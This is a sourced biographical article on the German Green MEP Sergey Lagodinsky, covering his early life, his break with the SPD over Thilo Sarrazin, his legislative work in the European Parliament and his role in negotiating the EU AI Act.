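# Sergey Lagodinsky: lawyer, Böll Foundation official and Green Member of the European Parliament

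## Who is Sergey Lagodinsky, and what did he do before entering Parliament?

Sergey Lagodinsky (born 1 December 1975) is a German lawyer and politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. He has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 and is now a vice-president of his parliamentary group, responsible for foreign affairs and digital policy, according to Global Data Innovation's profile *Dr. Sergey Lagodinsky*. He was one of the group's two negotiators on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Before entering Parliament, he worked for a Jewish advocacy organisation, a law firm and a political foundation, and belonged to a different party for ten years.

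Voters in the 27 EU countries elect 720 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) every five years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Parliament amends and adopts them together with the Council, where the governments of the member states vote. MEPs sit in groups by political outlook rather than by country. A group needs at least 23 MEPs from at least seven countries, and it receives staff, speaking time and a share of the committee seats. Lagodinsky's group, Greens/EFA, combines Green parties with the European Free Alliance of regionalist parties.

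Most of the detailed work happens in committees, such as those on legal affairs (JURI), on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), and on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). For each proposal, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts its position and leads the negotiations. The other groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. Parliament, Council and Commission usually settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. A shadow rapporteur from a small group cannot stop a law alone, and has the most leverage when the rapporteur needs that group's votes for a majority.

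### From Astrakhan to Berlin

Lagodinsky grew up in the Soviet Union, in Astrakhan, a Russian city on the Volga near the Caspian Sea. He attended Soviet schools, belonged to the Young Pioneers, the communist youth organisation, and was nine when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In The Parliament Magazine's *Sergey Lagodinsky on the importance of shoring up democratic institutions*, he recalled that newspapers and news programmes became "a sort of entertainment" under Gorbachev because people of all ages were learning new things from them. He calls himself "a perestroika kid", after Gorbachev's reform programme, and says he learned the value of political pluralism and open debate in those years.

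In 1993, shortly before his eighteenth birthday, he moved with his family to Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state. According to Melchers (2019), *»Wir stecken in einer globalen Konfrontation«*, an interview for the weekly Jungle World, he arrived as a "quota refugee", the category under which Germany admitted Jews from the former Soviet Union in those years. Lagodinsky has used this history in two rather different ways. He told Melchers that he would not call himself a refugee, since his family's journey bore no comparison with what people in Libya had to endure for the same chance. In *Bewerbung* (2023), his application for a place on the Greens' list for the next European election, he recalled feeling lost in an overcrowded refugee home. The two accounts are compatible, but the second was part of an appeal to party delegates in which he also promised to defend the right of asylum.

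He studied law at the University of Göttingen and took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School. He passed his second state examination in Berlin. German lawyers take this examination after a first one at the end of their university course and about two years of practical training in courts, public authorities and law offices. It confers the qualification for judicial office, which is required to become a judge or public prosecutor and, by the ordinary German route, to practise as an attorney. According to his own CV, he began practising law in 2010. He also holds a doctorate in law from Humboldt University in Berlin, with research on human rights, anti-discrimination law and freedom of speech.

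His first long post was at the Berlin office of the American Jewish Committee (AJC), a New York-based advocacy organisation, where he worked from 2003 to 2008. He began as programme director and later became an adviser, though published biographies disagree about whom he advised. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, which later employed him, gives his title as "Advisor to the Board" in *Sergey Lagodinsky*, while Humanity in Action (2019), an educational organisation on whose German advisory board he sits, says he advised the office's director.

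He was then a fellow at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, in 2008 and 2009, and a Yale World Fellow in 2010, on a programme that brings mid-career people from many countries to the university. In 2011 and 2012 he practised law at the Berlin office of Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, an international firm. He was also an elected representative in the Jewish Community of Berlin, the body to which the city's synagogues and many of its Jewish institutions belong, from 2008 to 2019.

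### The Jewish caucus and the break with the SPD

Lagodinsky had joined the Social Democratic Party (SPD), Germany's main centre-left party, in 2001. In April 2007, while still at the AJC, he helped to found its Caucus of Jewish Social Democrats and became one of its two speakers. The other was Peter Feldmann, a city councillor in Frankfurt. It was the first Jewish organisation inside a major German party since the Nazis took power in 1933, as The Jerusalem Post's *Jews form own caucus within German Social Democrat party* reported. The SPD already had comparable groups for women, Christians and business people. (The same article calls Lagodinsky a law professor, which seems to be a mistake: the only teaching on his CV is at Bard College and Leuphana University in 2017 and 2018.)

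The caucus's programme went beyond Jewish affairs. In JTA's *German Jews launch political group* (2007), Lagodinsky named the integration of immigrants "of Jewish and non-Jewish background", action against right-wing extremism, and the rights of Holocaust survivors. The founders placed themselves near Labor and Meretz, on the Israeli left, and wanted what they called a "realistic" view of Israeli politics. Lagodinsky also worked in the SPD's federal working group on integration and migration. In 2011 he contributed a chapter on the political positioning of Jews in Germany to the conference volume *Carlebach Konferenz 08*.

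That same spring he left the party over Thilo Sarrazin. Sarrazin had been an SPD member since 1973, Berlin's finance minister from 2002 to 2009, and then a board member of the Bundesbank, the German central bank. In August 2010 he published *Deutschland schafft sich ab* ("Germany is doing away with itself"). In it he portrayed Muslim immigrants as badly educated and dependent on welfare, claimed that intelligence is largely hereditary, and warned that a growing Muslim population threatened the country. The book had sold 1.3 million copies by the following April, according to The Independent's *Return of anti-Muslim author leaves German left wing in crisis*.

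Under Germany's law on political parties, only a party's internal arbitration tribunals can expel a member. They must find that the member deliberately broke the statutes, or seriously violated the party's principles or order, and gravely damaged the party. An earlier attempt to expel Sarrazin had failed this test. It concerned a 2009 magazine interview in which he described lower social classes as unproductive and said they would have to disappear over time. In March 2010 the SPD's Berlin state tribunal found no breach of party rules, though it warned him that the ruling was no licence for future provocations.

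After the book appeared, the party's national executive and its Berlin organisation opened a second case. According to Bundesschiedskommission der SPD's *Entscheidung* (2020), a later ruling by the party's highest tribunal, Sarrazin declared at the hearing on 21 April 2011 that he had never meant to discriminate against groups, particularly migrants, and that he would take care not to cast doubt in public on his commitment to social democratic principles. The applicants withdrew their motions and the tribunal closed the case.

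Lagodinsky resigned within days. He wrote to Andrea Nahles, the SPD's general secretary, that "as a Jewish person" he had seen in the party a chance to revive the long Jewish tradition in Germany together with other minorities and the majority, but that this hope was gone. The Local's *Sarrazin pardon sparks fierce SPD backlash* (2011) and The Independent both quoted the letter. He also said he could not stand to stay in a party that was afraid to confront Sarrazin "because they all agree with him down at the pub". He told Axelrod (2011), in *German party under fire over Sarrazin*, that the "hateful remarks" had stirred up resentment against minorities in Germany. Although Sarrazin had suggested that Jews carried superior genes, Lagodinsky objected to the book's effect on minorities in general, which fits the caucus's founding aim of working for immigrants of any background.

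The SPD leadership defended the settlement as fair and good for party unity. Nahles said that a party could not simply throw someone out, even for behaviour as controversial as Sarrazin's. The tribunal's chair, Sybille Uken, said the two sides had agreed not to let the SPD be divided, according to Middle East Forum's *Firebrand Politician Can Remain a Social Democrat*. Settling also made practical sense, because Sarrazin had threatened to appeal against any expulsion and the first attempt to expel him had failed.

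Christian Berg, who led the SPD's youth wing in Berlin, did not accept this. In *»Das ist lächerlich«* (Ströhlein 2011), Berg pointed out that the leadership had settled without waiting for a ruling. He said it did so because it wanted to keep the subject out of the election campaign. He sympathised with Lagodinsky's decision but wanted to stay and fight rather than leave the party to Sarrazin.

Polling gives some support to Lagodinsky's remark about the pub. A survey by the institute Infratest Dimap found that 62 per cent on the SPD side wanted Sarrazin to remain in the party and 31 per cent wanted him out. Fear of the party's own voters is therefore a plausible motive, but the survey does not prove it, because the legal obstacles were also real.

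The SPD expelled Sarrazin on its third attempt. A district tribunal ruled against him on 9 July 2019, a week after Lagodinsky took his seat in Parliament, and the highest tribunal confirmed the decision on 31 July 2020. According to DW's *Germany* (2020), Lars Klingbeil, then the party's general secretary, told reporters that Sarrazin could no longer spread "racist, anti-Muslim theses" under cover of SPD membership. By then the party could cite a new book, in which Sarrazin warned of a "hostile takeover" by Islam, and his appearances at events of Austria's far-right Freedom Party. It is therefore unclear whether the tribunals would have expelled him in 2011 had the SPD pressed on.

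Lagodinsky joined the Greens later in 2011. In 2012 and 2013 he chaired the party's branch in Pankow, a large district of Berlin.

### The book on antisemitism and free speech

The Sarrazin affair concerned what a party may demand of its members. Lagodinsky's book *Kontexte des Antisemitismus* (2013) addresses a separate question, what the state may forbid its citizens to say. Its subtitle translates as "Legal and social aspects of freedom of expression and its limits". The Böll Foundation, which dates the book to 2014, describes it as a study of the relationship between antisemitism and freedom of expression in Germany and in international law.

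Germany's constitution protects the expression of opinion and allows limits mainly through general laws, meaning laws not aimed at a particular opinion. The criminal code nevertheless punishes incitement to hatred against parts of the population and, since 1994, expressly punishes Holocaust denial. As written, the UN convention against racial discrimination goes further, obliging states to punish the spreading of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred.

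Berlin prosecutors dropped their investigation of Sarrazin's 2009 interview, citing freedom of expression. But in April 2013 the UN committee that supervises the convention concluded that his statements amounted to spreading ideas of racial superiority or hatred and contained elements of incitement to racial discrimination.

### The Böll Foundation and the road to Brussels

From 2012 until June 2019, Lagodinsky worked in Berlin at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens. Each of Germany's established parties has such a foundation. They run seminars, publish studies, award scholarships and keep offices abroad. They are legally separate from the parties, have their own governing bodies and are funded almost entirely with public money. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this funding in 1986 on the understanding that the foundations stay independent, so they may not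 pay for a party's election campaigns.

Lagodinsky headed the Böll Foundation's European Union and North America division, according to the foundation. Global Data Innovation says the division also covered Turkey. Lagodinsky later told The Parliament Magazine that working at the foundation and in other non-profit organisations had taught him why civil society must be free and able to work across borders.

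He was also a regular commentator in these years. He appeared on Deutsche Welle television, hosted political programmes on the Russian-language network RTVi, and wrote for several German newspapers. Some of his articles for the Berlin daily taz returned to the themes of his years in the SPD, which he had left over anti-Muslim prejudice. In May 2017 he called on society to show both solidarity and toughness when Jewish children and their parents face harassment at school. In April 2018 he criticised "progressive simplifiers", writing that Muslims are not "the Jews of today" but "the Muslims of today", and that social conditions are not to blame for hatred of Jews. This argument put him at odds with part of the left. Three months later he defended the footballer Mesut Özil, a German of Turkish descent, and accused the head of the German football association of turning the organisation into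 a new-right inquisition.

Another taz article, from June 2018, is closer to his later work as a legislator. In it, he argued that Poland's judicial reform was dismantling the separation of powers and that the EU had to respond, preferably in court.

By the spring of 2019 he was a candidate for the European Parliament. In the interview with Melchers at that time, he described the conflicts with Russia and Turkey as disputes over models of society as well as strategic interests. He saw an open model, with strong protection for minorities and basic rights, competing with a repressive, traditionalist one that had taken shape since about 2008 and by then had footholds in Hungary, Poland and even the United States.

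He also criticised his own country. He said Germany had pressed austerity on Greece with an air of moral superiority, and was ignoring its neighbours' fears for their existence with the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia. He argued that Germany owed its historical debt to all the peoples of the Soviet Union, including Ukrainians and Georgians, and not to the Kremlin.

He also wanted the EU to stop requiring unanimity for foreign-policy decisions. Melchers objected that this would make him unpopular in the German foreign ministry. Lagodinsky conceded that majority votes would produce decisions he disliked, including on Israel, whose interests Germany could no longer protect automatically. But he thought an EU unable to act was the greater risk, and that Germany would have to get used to competing for majorities and sometimes losing. He won his seat that May.

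## What offices has he held since 2019, and what has he done in them?

Lagodinsky was elected to the European Parliament on 26 May 2019 from twelfth place on the Green list. The Greens won 20.5 per cent of the German vote, almost twice their 2014 share, and 21 of the country's 96 seats. German voters choose a party list and cannot reorder its candidates, so a candidate's chances depend on the party's result and the place its delegates have given him.

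On 9 June 2024 the party fell to 11.9 per cent and 12 seats. Lagodinsky had risen to second place on its list, according to Table.Media's *Who the Greens/EFA have elected to the board* (2024). The German Greens reserve the odd-numbered places on their lists for women, so second is normally the highest place a man can reach. He therefore returned to Brussels with more standing in his party but in a smaller group, as Greens/EFA had shrunk from 74 members at the start of the 2019 term to 53 at the start of the next.

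### Committees, delegations and the group

Parltrack, an independent database that copies Parliament's published records, and his page on the Greens/EFA website give the following posts.

| Body | 2019–2024 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Affairs (JURI) | Vice-chair and group coordinator | Member and group coordinator |
| Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) | Substitute | None |
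| Foreign Affairs | Substitute | Member |
| Industry, Research and Energy | None | Substitute |
| Special Committee on AI in a Digital Age | Substitute, 2020–2022 | Committee no longer exists |
| Delegation for Turkey | Chair | Substitute |
| Delegation to the Euronest assembly | Member | Chair |
| Delegation for the United States | Substitute | Substitute |
| Delegation for Belarus | None | Member |
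| Greens/EFA group | Member | Vice-president |

JURI handles company law, copyright and cooperation between courts, among other subjects. Lagodinsky became one of its vice-chairs on 10 July 2019, eight days after taking his seat, and held the post until the term ended in July 2024. A vice-chair presides when the chair is away and helps to organise the committee's work, but has the same single vote as other members.

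A coordinator is less visible but probably has more influence over legislation. Each political group has one coordinator per committee. The coordinators decide together which group gets each report, and each prepares their own group's position for votes. JURI also advises other committees on proposals in its field, and in February 2026 Lagodinsky was the rapporteur for its opinion on the AI Omnibus, the law that amends and delays parts of the AI Act.

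A substitute may speak, table amendments and serve as rapporteur, but votes only when a full member from the same group is absent. Lagodinsky did some of his most important work in LIBE, though he was never a full member. The Warsaw Security Forum's biography of him called him a member of the industry committee in 2024 and a substitute in 2025. Parliament's record lists him as a substitute, appointed on 19 July 2024.

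Lagodinsky joined the delegation to the EU-Turkey Joint Parliamentary Committee in July 2019 and chaired it from 26 September 2019 to 15 July 2024. Delegations maintain contact with parliaments outside the EU. They hold meetings, question ministers and issue statements, but they do not make law. Relations between the EU and Turkey were poor while he was chair. EU governments had declared Turkey's membership talks, which opened in 2005, at a standstill in 2018, and the talks did not resume during his term. The delegation's members chose a Greek conservative, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, as the next chair on 3 October 2024, according to the European Parliament.

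He now chairs the delegation to Euronest, an assembly that brings MEPs together with parliamentarians from Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. As chair, he is also co-president of the assembly, a role he shares with a parliamentarian from the eastern partner countries. Euronest's resolutions are not binding, but its meetings give him regular access to politicians from Ukraine and Moldova, which have both been negotiating to join the EU since 2024.

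The Greens/EFA group elected him a vice-president on 25 June 2024, according to Paquiry (2024), *Greens/EFA group elect Vice-Presidents and Treasurer*, published by the news service Agence Europe. He was one of six elected, including the treasurer. The vice-presidents and the group's two co-presidents form its bureau, which directs the group's strategy, staff and money. In October 2026 the group re-elected Terry Reintke and Nicolae Ștefănuță as co-presidents for the rest of the term, according to Bonini (2026), *Terry Reintke e Nicolae Ștefănuță rieletti co-presidenti del gruppo dei Verdi*.

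### A legal form for European associations

The law most closely tied to Lagodinsky's own initiative concerns associations, the usual legal form of clubs, charities and campaign groups. A business that works across the EU can register as a European company, a form created in 2001, but associations have no equivalent. An association active in several countries must deal with a different law in each, and often has to found a separate body there to open an office, hire staff or raise money. The Commission proposed a European association in the early 1990s, but the governments never agreed on it and the Commission withdrew the proposal in the 2000s.

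Lagodinsky was the rapporteur for a request, which Parliament adopted in February 2022, that the Commission propose two laws on non-profit organisations. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, but Parliament can ask it to do so and attach drafts. One draft was a regulation creating a European association, a legal form that groups could choose instead of a national one. The other was a directive setting minimum standards for how member states treat non-profit organisations. The Court of Justice of the EU had ruled in 2020 that Hungary's restrictions on foreign-funded associations broke EU law, and common standards would have given organisations in a similar position more EU law to rely on.

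The Commission responded in September 2023 with a narrower proposal that left out the general minimum standards. Its proposed directive would require every member state to add a new legal form, the "European cross-border association", to its national law. A non-profit association active in at least two member states could register once, and the other states would have to recognise it. It could also move its registered office to another country without dissolving.

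A regulation creating a wholly new European legal form would probably have needed the agreement of every government. The Commission instead proposed a directive based on the EU's powers over the internal market, which needed only a qualified majority in the Council. But the new form would then depend on 27 national laws, which could differ in detail.

Lagodinsky was again the rapporteur, and Parliament adopted its position in March 2024. The governments had not agreed on theirs when his first term ended that July, so trilogues could not begin. His initiative had led to a formal proposal, which many such requests never do, but the proposal had not become law.

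### Data protection and other legislation

Another proposal he led did become law, though he did not finish the work himself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where the company has its main EU base. Many large technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so a person in Germany might complain to a German authority and then wait for an Irish one, under procedural rules that differed from country to country. Critics blamed this arrangement for years of delay.

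In July 2023 the Commission proposed common procedures for such cases, and Lagodinsky became LIBE's rapporteur. He helped shape the position Parliament adopted in April 2024, two months before the election. He then left LIBE, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of his group, took over the file. She negotiated the agreement with the Council in June 2025, and the regulation became law at the end of that year. It sets deadlines for investigations and common rules on the rights of complainants and the companies investigated.

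More often he was a shadow rapporteur, negotiating for his group. He did this for the e-evidence regulation of 2023, which lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data for a criminal case. He also did it for the 2024 directive on defective products, which made clear that producers are liable for faulty software, and for a directive on confiscating criminal assets. He drafted LIBE's opinions on the Data Governance Act and the Data Act, two laws on accessing and reusing data.

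He also wrote five opinions for JURI on the legal basis of proposed laws, meaning the treaty article on which a law rests. The choice of article can determine whether the Council must agree unanimously, as the associations proposal showed. He was also the rapporteur in several immunity cases. National authorities may need Parliament's consent to prosecute an MEP, and JURI recommends whether to give it. Three of his cases concerned requests to lift the immunity of Ioannis Lagos, who had entered Parliament for the Greek neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn; Georgios Kyrtsos, another Greek MEP; and Anna Júlia Donáth, a Hungarian liberal. In a fourth, Carles Puigdemont, the former head of the Catalan government, had asked Parliament to defend his immunity.

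By August 2024, Parltrack had counted 2,761 amendments with Lagodinsky's name on them. Of these, 601 concerned the AI Act, 180 electronic evidence, 126 asset recovery and 123 the Data Act. These figures are a better guide to where he and his staff spent their time than to his influence. MEPs often sign amendments jointly, and he shared 473 of his with Alexandra Geese, another German Green, and 452 with Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. The count also doesn't separate amendments that Parliament adopted from those it rejected.

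### Russia, Turkey and the United States

Lagodinsky's foreign-policy work in Parliament has centred on Russia, Turkey and the United States, which all featured in his 2019 account of competing models of society. He was his group's spokesperson on Turkey and Russia in his first term, according to the conference organiser Progressive Governance, and now speaks for it on Russia and the United States. On Russia, he was shadow rapporteur for two reports on its political relations with the EU. He signed 59 amendments to the first, in 2021, and 108 to the second, which Parliament began in 2023, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2026 he took part in a debate on the war and Europe's contribution to "a just peace". On Turkey, he was shadow rapporteur for three successive reports on its progress towards EU membership. The Russia and Turkey reports are not binding, because the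 governments decide most EU foreign policy, usually under the unanimity rule he had opposed in 2019. On the United States, he spoke in a debate on 11 February 2026 about state violence in Minneapolis and the rule of law, according to his page on Parliament's website.

### Coalition talks and a candidacy in Germany

Lagodinsky has also kept a role in German politics. After the federal election of September 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats negotiated a coalition through working groups, each of which drafted part of the programme. He joined the Green team in the group on internal security, civil rights and consumer protection. The coalition agreement of November 2021 rejected biometric recognition for surveillance, a subject on which he was then preparing to negotiate in Brussels. Opposing this was already Green policy, and the Free Democrats agreed, so the clause does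 not show how much influence he had.

In early January 2025 he announced that he would seek the Green candidacy for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in Berlin-Pankow, where he had chaired the party branch. Winning the seat that February would have required him to leave the European Parliament, since EU law bars its members from also sitting in a national parliament. He withdrew within days and endorsed Julia Schneider, a member of Berlin's state parliament, who won the constituency.

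Most recently, Lagodinsky led the Green team in the working group on security and internal affairs during coalition talks in Berlin. The Left party, the Greens and the SPD opened the talks on 2 November, after the state election of September 2026, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Regierungsbildung* (2026) reported. The Left's Elif Eralp hopes to become governing mayor. The working group's subjects matter more than they would in an ordinary city because Berlin is also a state, and German states run their own police forces and domestic intelligence services. The day before the talks began, Lagodinsky called for a pragmatic course, according to *Berliner Koalitionsverhandlungen* (2026), a report on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten.de.

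The three parties had not reached an agreement by 4 December. They planned to present one in early January 2027 and decide on it in the second half of that month, according to the German news agency dpa's *Koalitionsvertrag soll bis Anfang 2027 stehen*. Members of the Left and the SPD will vote on the text. The Greens will consult their members online, but a party conference will make the final decision.

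Money had become the main difficulty in the negotiations. Berlin's audit office had criticised the state's finances, and the Stability Council, which monitors federal and state budgets, was examining whether Berlin was at risk of a budgetary emergency. Rada (2026), in *Koalitionsverhandlungen in Berlin*, described how the negotiators were lowering expectations in response. Werner Graf, one of the leading Green negotiators, said the parties would have to look each other in the eye at the end and see what was possible. Funding for large projects was not yet secure. Any costly promise from Lagodinsky's working group, such as additional police posts, would also depend on what the parties agreed in that final round.

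## What part did he play in negotiating the AI Act?

Lagodinsky signed 601 amendments on the AI Act, which was negotiated from April 2021 to March 2024. The IMCO and LIBE committees shared responsibility for the law. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, in IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, in LIBE. Greens/EFA therefore had two negotiators, Lagodinsky in LIBE and Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO. Both negotiators signed a later letter to the Commission that gives these titles (Voss, Clune and colleagues, 2025). In public, Lagodinsky spoke mostly about bans and fundamental rights, while van Sparrentak spoke more about large AI models.

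### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. It prohibits a few practices, such as "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers AI used in listed fields such as hiring, education and border control or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, control the quality of their data and keep logs. In most cases they check their own compliance. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses face few duties or none.

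General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because they have no single use. A company can use the same language model to write advertisements or to rank job applicants, and only the ranking is high-risk. The Act therefore places separate duties on the companies that build such models.

### From the Commission's proposal to Parliament's position

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, which were then almost unknown to the public, as Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) points out. It would have banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims and missing children, prevent attacks and track down suspects. It would have left most emotion recognition and predictive policing legal, subject to conditions.

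The Greens wanted to remove the exceptions for facial recognition and add further bans. They also wanted rules on energy use and a requirement that organisations assess the effect on people's rights before using high-risk systems. MEPs tabled about 3,300 amendments in all.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 added another subject to the negotiations. On 11 May 2023, IMCO and LIBE agreed on duties for providers of "foundation models", as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) reported. The committees defined these as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, have the models tested and register them in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted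 material used in training.

Commenting on this vote, Lagodinsky said in German that "AI systems like ChatGPT consume enormous amounts of energy," according to W&V's *Das fordert das Europaparlament zur Regulierung von KI*. He wanted providers to design such systems efficiently and disclose the resources they consume.

The full Parliament debated the text on 13 June. By then the main threat to the committees' compromise was an amendment to restore exceptions for facial recognition, tabled by the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, argued that police needed the technology to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals. He said that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. That figure is evidence that speed matters in such cases, but not that facial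 recognition would find the children sooner. Petar Vitanov, the Social Democrats' negotiator in LIBE, had anticipated this argument earlier in the debate, saying that people who wanted to hide from such systems would always find a way and that the innocent would suffer.

Lagodinsky told the EPP to respect the compromise. Speaking in German, he defended the bans by joking that Parliament was stopping technologies that claimed to detect whether the EPP's leader, Manfred Weber, was happy or cross. He said that MEPs were neither the Chinese People's Congress nor the Russian Duma and did not want mass surveillance with AI. He also stressed that the law would leave most applications alone, and called its approach "Technologierealismus", a position between optimism and pessimism about technology. He did not mention large models, but van Sparrentak called for rules instead of self-regulation for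 models such as ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023), the official record of the debate under its Irish title.

The next day Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Lagodinsky welcomed the bans on biometric mass surveillance, on predictive policing and on systems that recognise emotions, gender or sexual orientation. He said that none of them had been in the Commission's proposal and called them "a big win for our group". His claim is slightly overstated on surveillance, because the Commission had proposed a ban with exceptions and Parliament removed the exceptions. Many members outside the Greens also voted for the position, and Tudorache had said in the debate that all the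 political groups agreed on the rules for foundation models.

Some critics thought even this version was too weak. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) welcomed the vote but objected that the bans on surveillance did not protect migrants at the EU's borders. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, complained that employers could still monitor their workers with AI without consent.

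### The dispute over general-purpose models

Parliament's position was its opening offer in the trilogues with the Council. By the autumn of 2023 the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, was working on a compromise with two levels of duties. All foundation models would face basic requirements on transparency and documentation, and the most powerful or widely used ones would face more, as Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* explained. The stricter level included red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards) before release and outside audits afterwards.

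On 10 November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy would not accept this. A week later the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two levels, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper.

They wanted the law to regulate AI systems and their uses, and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under such a code, a company would publish a data sheet on each model with its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines. Companies would face no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn and quoted its central argument, that the risks of AI come from its applications and not from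 the underlying technology.

This argument follows from the design of the Act, which had always tied duties to how AI was used. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, went further. It argued that a model's size was no measure of its risk, and that a provider could neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of everything others built on its model. It also warned that strict rules would drive AI companies and experts out of Europe. The governments were also thinking of their national companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young developers of large models that were lobbying against the rules.

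Supporters of binding rules argued that a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it. The companies that build those products often cannot see the training data or afford to test the model thoroughly. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) said the paper would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of businesses and public agencies, and asked how a code could be mandatory without enforcement.

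Bitkom was right that no provider can predict every use of its model. But a provider can document how it trained the model, test it for known dangers and pass on the results, and often nobody else can. Bitkom's argument was therefore stronger against making providers responsible for all the consequences than against the more limited duties in the Spanish compromise.

Under the Council's rules, France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the Act. A law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and these three countries have nearly half the population between them. Table.Media did not expect a majority in the Council for rules on foundation models. A meeting of the shadow rapporteurs planned for 20 November did not take place, and another round of technical talks a week later ended without progress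 on those rules, Agence Europe reported. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) described the whole law as "faltering in the home stretch".

The paper also put the German Greens on both sides of the dispute. They belonged to the governing coalition in Berlin, and a Green, Robert Habeck, headed the economics ministry, which shared responsibility for the German position. Lagodinsky was negotiating for a Parliament that had voted for the opposite position. The best-documented objections from Parliament's side came from Benifei, who had said three days before the paper appeared that moving the rules out of the law and into later decisions was "not the desired scenario".

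### The December deal

The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and ended late on 8 December. Accounts of the negotiating time range from 36 to 38 hours. Van Sparrentak, who sat through it, later called the length "ridiculous".

Parliament got binding duties for model providers, though fewer than it had asked for. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- prepare technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
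- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), along with information about its design and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

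Article 55 adds further duties for providers of those models. They must evaluate the models, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The law presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

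The three governments had not kept foundation models out of the law, but it included their idea of a code in another form. Negotiators added codes of practice during the trilogues, apparently in response to the November paper, as neither Parliament's nor the Council's earlier draft had provided for them. A provider can use such a code to show that it meets its legal duties, but the code does not replace them.

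*Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023), a legal scholar's first reaction to the deal, called the agreement extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open-source software. Verfassungsblog later pointed out that providers of models below the computing-power threshold had no duty to reduce their models' risks. It also objected to using computing power as the test, because this measures a technical property rather than a model's effect on society. Bitkom had made a similar complaint about model size, though it wanted fewer rules and Verfassungsblog wanted more. When the text was new, OpenAI's GPT-4 was thought to be close to the threshold and very few models exceeded it. Training runs have grown since, so the stricter duties now apply to many more models.

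Lagodinsky's share in the rules on general-purpose models is hard to establish because the trilogues were held in private. In the debate before the final vote, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, credited the initiative for these rules to Parliament, its rapporteurs and its shadow rapporteurs, a group of about a dozen people that included Lagodinsky. In the same debate, Lagodinsky listed "the regulation of foundational models" among the law's achievements but did not claim it for himself or his group. Van Sparrentak was more specific about what the Greens had failed to get. She had wanted compulsory tests for every large language model and image generator, but the final text required them only for the largest.

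### The vote of March 2024 and the gains he claimed

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The Council approved it on 21 May.

The day before the vote, Lagodinsky said the law was "weaker than the regulation that we, as this Parliament, have wished" but much better than "an AI Wild West". He would have liked a complete ban on biometric facial recognition, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). In a Greens/EFA press release after the vote, he said the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but that the Greens had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. He also credited his group with bans on some emotion recognition and predictive policing, with impact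 assessments and with environmental duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text it adopted in that vote, contains all of these, mostly in a narrower form than Parliament had wanted in June 2023.

| Subject | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Text adopted in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
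| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting crime from profiling, including by location or past offences | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Live facial recognition in public | Complete ban | Ban with exceptions for police |
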